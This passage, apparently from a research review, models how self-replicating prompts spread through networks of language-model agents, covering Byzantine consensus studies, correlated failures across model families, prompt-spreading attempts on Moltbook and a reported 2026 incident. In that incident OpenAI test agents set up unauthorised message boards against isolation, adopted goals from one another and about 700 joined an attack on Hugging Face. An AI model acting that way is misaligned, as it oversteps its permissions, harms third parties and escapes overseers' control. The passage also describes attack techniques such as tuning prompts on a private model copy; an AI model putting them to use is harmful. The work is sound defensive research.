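- If x × k* is below 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k* links meets both requirements, where such a network exists. No other sufficiently accurate network has a lower R0.

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents that each answer correctly 65% of the time. For the majority to be right 90% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 links. They assume 0.12 exposures per link and vary the chance of adoption. The last column applies to networks where every agent has the same number of links.

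| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | Transmissions per link (x) | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.02 | 16 to 31 (any number from the minimum up) |
| 1/3 | 0.04 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 0.08 | None |

In the last row, containment allows at most 12 links but accuracy requires 16, so an operator would have to make agents harder to convince, correct them faster, or accept lower accuracy.

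The risk of an outbreak rises gradually, with no sudden jump at the upper limit. Niu and colleagues simulated these networks and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With a one-third chance of adoption, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links and 19.6% at 30 links, where R0 was 1.2. With a two-thirds chance, the rate was 26.6% even at the minimum of 16 links.

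The upper limit on links disappears if each sender divides a fixed budget of influence among its recipients, because R0 then no longer depends on density. Density still affected the size of outbreaks in the simulations, and at an R0 of 1.2, between 16% and 28% of runs became outbreaks, depending on the number of links. Voting protocols don't divide influence, because every member needs every vote in full. A cap on the total free text an agent may send per round would come closer to a fixed budget.

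Niu and colleagues' test on six grok-4.3 agents gives only limited support to the case for containment. One third of neighbours adopted the false answer at every density, but the test's design produced that fraction. The agents' own sources had displayed reliabilities of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90, and the false report had 0.80. The model always chose the answer with the higher displayed reliability, so only the two agents with the lowest values could adopt the false answer.

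This also explains why the false answer's final reach was no greater with five links per agent than with four. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, it reached 20% of the other agents when each had two links, and one third, the most the design allowed, when each had four or five. The experiment confirms that more links expose more neighbours, as Niu and colleagues say, but it didn't measure how readily agents believe each other without such labels. It also didn't test the accuracy requirement, which assumes that agents make independent errors.

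### What three consensus studies assume about faulty agents

Several research groups have adapted Byzantine agreement to language-model agents. In three of their studies, some agents read free text written by others, but none of these studies models the case where a message turns an honest agent into a faulty one.

The simplest case is the number-agreement game of Berdoz and colleagues. The simulator assigns each agent an honest or Byzantine role for the whole run. Every proposal comes with a written justification that all the other agents read. If a justification persuaded an honest agent to sabotage the group, the simulator would still count that agent as honest and would record only a failure to agree.

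Their results also suggest that making agents more suspicious makes it harder for them to agree. In runs without any saboteur, telling Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present lowered the share of valid agreements from 75% to 59%. A warning in agents' instructions nearly stopped the action prompts that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, but they didn't measure whether warned agents found it harder to agree.

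Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, also class every agent as honest or Byzantine for the whole run. In their system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question without communicating with each other. Evaluator agents read the answers and score them on five criteria. The evaluators then exchange only their scores and combine them with a geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of extreme scores cannot pull far.

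This layout contains an infection better than its fault model suggests. Free text passes only from workers to evaluators, so the next-generation matrix has a single nonzero entry and its spectral radius is zero. A chain of infections therefore ends after one step. But that step may be enough to push the number of faulty evaluators past the bound, because every evaluator reads every answer. In one test with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when up to six colluding evaluators were added, but chose a saboteur's answer when there were seven. Each honest evaluator converted by an infected answer would remove one honest score and add a false one. Jo and Park's simulated saboteurs inserted advertisements and altered numbers, but did not try to take over the evaluators.

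Jo and Park suggest adding rounds of debate in which workers read each other's answers or revise their own after feedback from the evaluators. Either change would let an infection return to the workers, so R0 would no longer be zero.

DecentLLMs relies on established tools, including a broadcast protocol that stops a sender from giving different agents different answers. Chu cites it as a proof that no classical protocol can handle agents with random outputs, but it contains no such proof.

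Lee and colleagues come closest to allowing for agents that change. In their F-local model, each reliable agent may have at most F Byzantine neighbours. An agent counts as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in at least one round, whether from malice or by mistake. An honest agent that is misled by a peer in round three and repeats the error therefore counts as Byzantine for the whole run. The model can cover such conversions only if F is large enough to account for every agent that ever goes wrong. This makes F a limit on the total ever infected, which is the strictest kind of limit. Lee and colleagues do describe mistaken agents as temporarily Byzantine, since discussion may correct them, but their model includes no rate at which reliable agents go wrong.

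*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that seven-agent networks could keep consensus with up to six malicious agents, far beyond the one-third limit. Its protocol gives more weight to answers whose senders report high confidence. Lee and colleagues tested this rival protocol but let the saboteurs lie about their confidence, as a Byzantine agent may. With three saboteurs among seven agents, the accuracy of the four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 100% to 10%. Nothing self-replicated, but by Lee and colleagues' definition the group went from three Byzantine agents to nearly seven on most problems.

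With their own protocol, honest accuracy fell only to 93%. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to F of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Even so, the remaining errors broke the protocol's assumption that no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. The researchers set F at three, and in a fully connected group with three saboteurs, one misled honest agent gives every other honest agent a fourth Byzantine neighbour.

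This filter would probably act too late to stop a self-replicating prompt, because an agent has to read a message to score it. The protocol also requires each agent to have at least F + 1 neighbours, so tolerating more faults requires more links, which raises R0, as in the all-to-all example. Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven and nine agents that gave short answers without tools, and their saboteurs only replayed wrong answers from a weaker model.

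### Agents that fall for the same prompt

All the calculations so far treat p as an independent chance for each reader. Agents that run on the same model may instead all resist a prompt or all adopt it. Suppose an infected answer has a 5% chance of converting each of nine evaluators in a system like DecentLLMs, whose stated condition allows three of the nine to be Byzantine. If the evaluators respond independently, the answer converts four or more of them about 0.06% of the time. If they always respond alike, it converts all nine 5% of the time, so it exceeds the limit about 80 times as often. The average number of conversions is the same in both cases.

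An attacker can make this worse by trying prompts on a private copy of the model and releasing only one that works. The average infection chance across many prompts then matters little, because the agents receive only a prompt they are susceptible to.

Such uniformity is common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews 15 designs for trading agents, 12 of which run on models from the GPT-4 family. Shared components have a similar effect. Matsuoka points out that a popular add-on or a shared memory record can compromise many agents at once without any of them infecting another. R0 doesn't include these outside infections.

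Using several model families can keep the number of faulty agents within the bound even if an infection still spreads. If a prompt works on only one family, and no family runs more than f of the agents, it cannot infect more than f agents, whatever the value of R0. A group of 3f + 1 agents needs at least four families for this, because three families of f agents cover only 3f. For example, a group of 31 could use four families of seven or eight agents, each within the limit of ten. If an attacker has two prompts that work on different families, the group needs at least seven families.

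*Semantic Quorum Assurance* applies a version of this idea to its validators. It estimates how often each pair makes the same mistakes and only selects groups whose correlations stay under a limit, which is stricter for riskier changes. Without better data, it assumes that failures are highly or even perfectly correlated among validators from the same model family. In tests on 500 simulated changes to computer systems, the full method, which combines diversity with other safeguards, approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator.

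Different families may still share weaknesses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also cites a study in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Correlated errors also weaken the accuracy benefit of extra links in the reliability–contagion theorem, because those links add less information but expose agents to just as many messages.

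However, wrong answers to test questions are only indirect evidence about infection. A direct test would measure how often both models in a pair adopt the same self-replicating prompt. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* lists a similar measurement, how often the same attack succeeds against both models, as an open problem. Until researchers measure this, an operator cannot know whether four families of models provide four independent defences or closer to one.

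## What has been seen in deployed systems

The best-documented cases from 2026 don't show an outbreak with R0 above 1 outside experiments. On the agent forum Moltbook, several people tried to start one, but their prompts hardly spread. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, hundreds of agents took up the same unauthorised behaviour, but the published records don't show how many of them picked it up from other agents.

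A large number of infected agents doesn't prove that R0 is above 1, because a single source with many readers could have infected them all directly. Better evidence would be infections traced from agent to agent over several generations, averaging more than one per infected agent when the count includes agents that infected nobody. One long chain isn't enough, because even at R0 = 0.8, about one seed in six starts a chain that reaches a third generation if agents recover at a constant rate. An outbreak with R0 above 1 should also keep growing after its original source stops.

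### Attempts to spread prompts on Moltbook

Moltbook launched in late January 2026. Only agents can post there, though people own and instruct them. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 27,269 agents, 137,000 posts and 345,000 comments over nine days.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts, dating up to 18 March 2026, for self-replicating prompts. They narrowed them down in three steps:

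- Removing a spam campaign for a crypto token left 700,000 posts.
- A keyword filter, which looked for requests to repost a text or change an agent's instructions, left about 35,000.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of these were real attempts to spread something from agent to agent. About 2,000 posts by about 400 authors remained.

The researchers then looked for copies of these posts by searching for shared links or unusual words, identical passages, and similar overall content. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In nearly every cluster that looked like successful spread at first, one agent or a handful had written most of the posts. The other agents stopped soon after those agents did.

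In the most prominent case, posts invited agents to write in a particular sub-forum and repeat the invitation in all their later posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted at the same steady rate and produced most of the activity. Some other agents accepted the invitation, but the sub-forum went quiet once the seven accounts stopped, so the invitation spread one hop at most.

The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a religion for agents. A single agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. Crustafarianism was also popular with people, so some agents may have heard of it from their owners. Some of the posts included an installation command that was supposed to rewrite an agent's instructions, but agents other than the main poster wrote fewer than ten of these.

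These results put a rough limit on R0. If each of the 400 authors was a separate seed and agents recovered at a constant rate, about 105 of the seeds would have led to a second hop at R0 = 0.8, and about 13 at R0 = 0.2. The researchers found one possible case, so R0 was probably well below 0.2 for a typical attempt.

But the search covered only public posts. It would have missed agents that carried a prompt without posting it, passed it on privately or reworded it heavily. Public posts also don't show whether an agent or its owner decided to write them. Michael Riegler, who studied the site at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, points out in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people were manipulating the bots too.

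Attackers may also have had little reason to write prompts that replicate. Any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so Papadopoulos and colleagues think flooding the site with automated posts might be easier.

### Why posts spread prompts poorly

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of Moltbook, where prompts had to spread through posts. They used the same method that had produced prompts able to infect about half of their targets in one-to-one meetings, but found none that spread there.

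They suggest several reasons. Agents were more suspicious of content from a social network than of direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When a post did infect an agent, that agent's own posts diluted the prompt. Dilution takes effect only after the first hop, so a single-hop test would overestimate R0 on such a site.

One version did spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but it relied partly on conventional malware to copy itself.

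### Counting attempts does not measure infection

The claim that about 2.6% of Moltbook posts contained hidden instructions goes back to Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). It found 506 prompt injection attacks in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. Dividing 506 by the number of posts gives 2.6%, while including the comments gives 2.2%. The report's abstract describes the attacks as aimed at AI readers, but not as hidden.

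Other counts differ widely because they use different definitions and samples. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* classified 10% of 137,014 Moltbook items as injection attempts. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted only attempts to spread from agent to agent, so the 2,000 posts they identified are 0.3% of the 700,000 they examined.

These figures measure exposure. They don't show how many agents read an attack, obeyed it or passed it on. Suppose an agent reads 100 posts a day, of which 2.6 contain an attack. If one attack in ten succeeds, the agent is compromised about every four days. If one in a thousand succeeds, it takes about a year. Even with a known success rate, this calculation gives only the rate of seeding from outside, which β doesn't include.

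In a field test, the security research group Zenity Labs posted links to its own website on Moltbook. More than 1,000 separate agent installations followed the links within a week, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. This shows that posts can influence many agents directly. The test doesn't give an infection chance, because the number of agents that read the posts is unknown, and following a link doesn't pass anything on to other agents.

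### OpenAI's agents on unauthorised message boards

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests started using a shared service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The tests were not a deployed product, but nobody had designed them to study contagion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main board. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

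Those 700 agents were 58% of the board's participants but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Whether 700 faulty agents would exceed a one-third bound therefore depends on which agents count as the group.

There is evidence that agents adopted goals from one another and passed them on. This is the closest equivalent to a self-replicating prompt, which neither METR nor OpenAI describes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes of the agents' behaviour. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted its approval. Other agents refused to take part. METR found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had assignments that led back to the same coordinator, sometimes through other agents.

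After one agent posted a successful first step in the attack, the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. All of them could read the same board, so a few posts could have caused this rise by recruiting most of them directly, without a chain of infections.

### Contagion, common causes and independent discovery

Agents may also behave alike because they share a task or training, or because each discovers the same idea. Wu and colleagues say it is impossible to tell from the agents' convergence on a shared board whether the cause was hidden contact, common inputs or independent discovery.

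There is good evidence of independent discovery. Agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes two more boards on the same service and at least two meeting places on the open internet.

The history of personal mailboxes on the board shows how independent invention and copying can produce the same behaviour. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would follow the convention. Without that written reasoning, the copying would have looked like another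 independent invention.

The agents also had important things in common. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents with harder tasks or more time to reason could also be more likely to join the board. About 95% of the participants ran on the same internal model, and OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded the use of improvised channels.

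Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. Exponential growth at the initial rate would have brought the number to about 2,800. Growth may have slowed because most of the agents already looking for help had found the board, or because a contagion was running out of susceptible agents, so it doesn't show whether participation spread by contagion. Participation later rose again as OpenAI launched more agents.

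The cause matters because it determines what would stop the behaviour. Erasing messages can end a contagion, but it doesn't remove a tendency that agents acquired in training. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing the service, but agents built a new one two days later.

The incident gives no usable recovery rate either. Many of the agents stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because something outside the board ended their runs, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Neither event shows how long the agents would otherwise have kept pursuing the attack. The board also remained after many of its users had stopped, and a later group of agents rediscovered it and adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had left behind.

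A second case became public in September 2026. CPO Magazine reports that agents, many of which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had left about 18,000 posts on DSEWiki, an obscure public site. The agents had the same web-search task, so a common input is again a possible explanation. The number of posts doesn't show how many agents took part or how many recruited others.

### What an operator would have to record

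Public posts are not enough to estimate β and γ, because an operator needs to know who infected whom and how long each infection lasted.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent read, with the time and the author | Counting contacts, including those that infected nobody |
| Regular copies of each agent's instructions, memory and files | Dating infections, even in agents that do no visible harm |
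| Everything each agent wrote | Finding out whether infected agents passed the prompt on |
| Model, task and start time of every agent, including those never exposed | Telling contagion from a common cause |
| Time and method of each cleanup, with a later check for surviving copies | Measuring recovery |
| Time and reason each run ended | Telling cleanups from unrelated shutdowns |

The list of contacts may be incomplete even if the operator records every official message. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for testing agents and confirmed that in one of them data could pass between runs that were supposed to be separate.

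With these records, both rates follow from the number of infected agent-hours, which is the total time that all agents spent infected:

- β ≈ infections caused by other agents / (infected agent-hours × average susceptible share)
- γ ≈ recoveries / infected agent-hours

The agent-hours must include agents that are still infected when the record ends. Leaving them out would make infections seem shorter than they are.

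Suppose an operator records 600 infected agent-hours, 30 new infections and 24 recoveries, with three quarters of the agents susceptible on average. Then β is 30/450, or 0.067 per hour, γ is 0.04 per hour, and R0 is about 1.7, which is above the SIS limit of 1.5 for a one-third bound on faulty agents. But if 12 of the 30 infections came from a web page rather than from other agents, β is only 0.04 and R0 is 1. Even if all 30 came from other agents, so few events leave a 95% interval for R0 of roughly 1.0 to 2.9.

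A small experiment would help to distinguish contagion from a common cause. The operator could delay messages to a randomly chosen half of the agents. If those agents take up the behaviour as early as the others, the messages are probably not responsible. METR's transcripts don't allow a similar comparison because they come from agents that had encountered the board.

Probably no single party has all the necessary records for Moltbook, because the site can log what agents fetch, but thousands of separate owners hold the agents' memories. A company that runs all its own agents is better placed to collect these records, provided it logs the precise time of each action. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR did not include these times, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.
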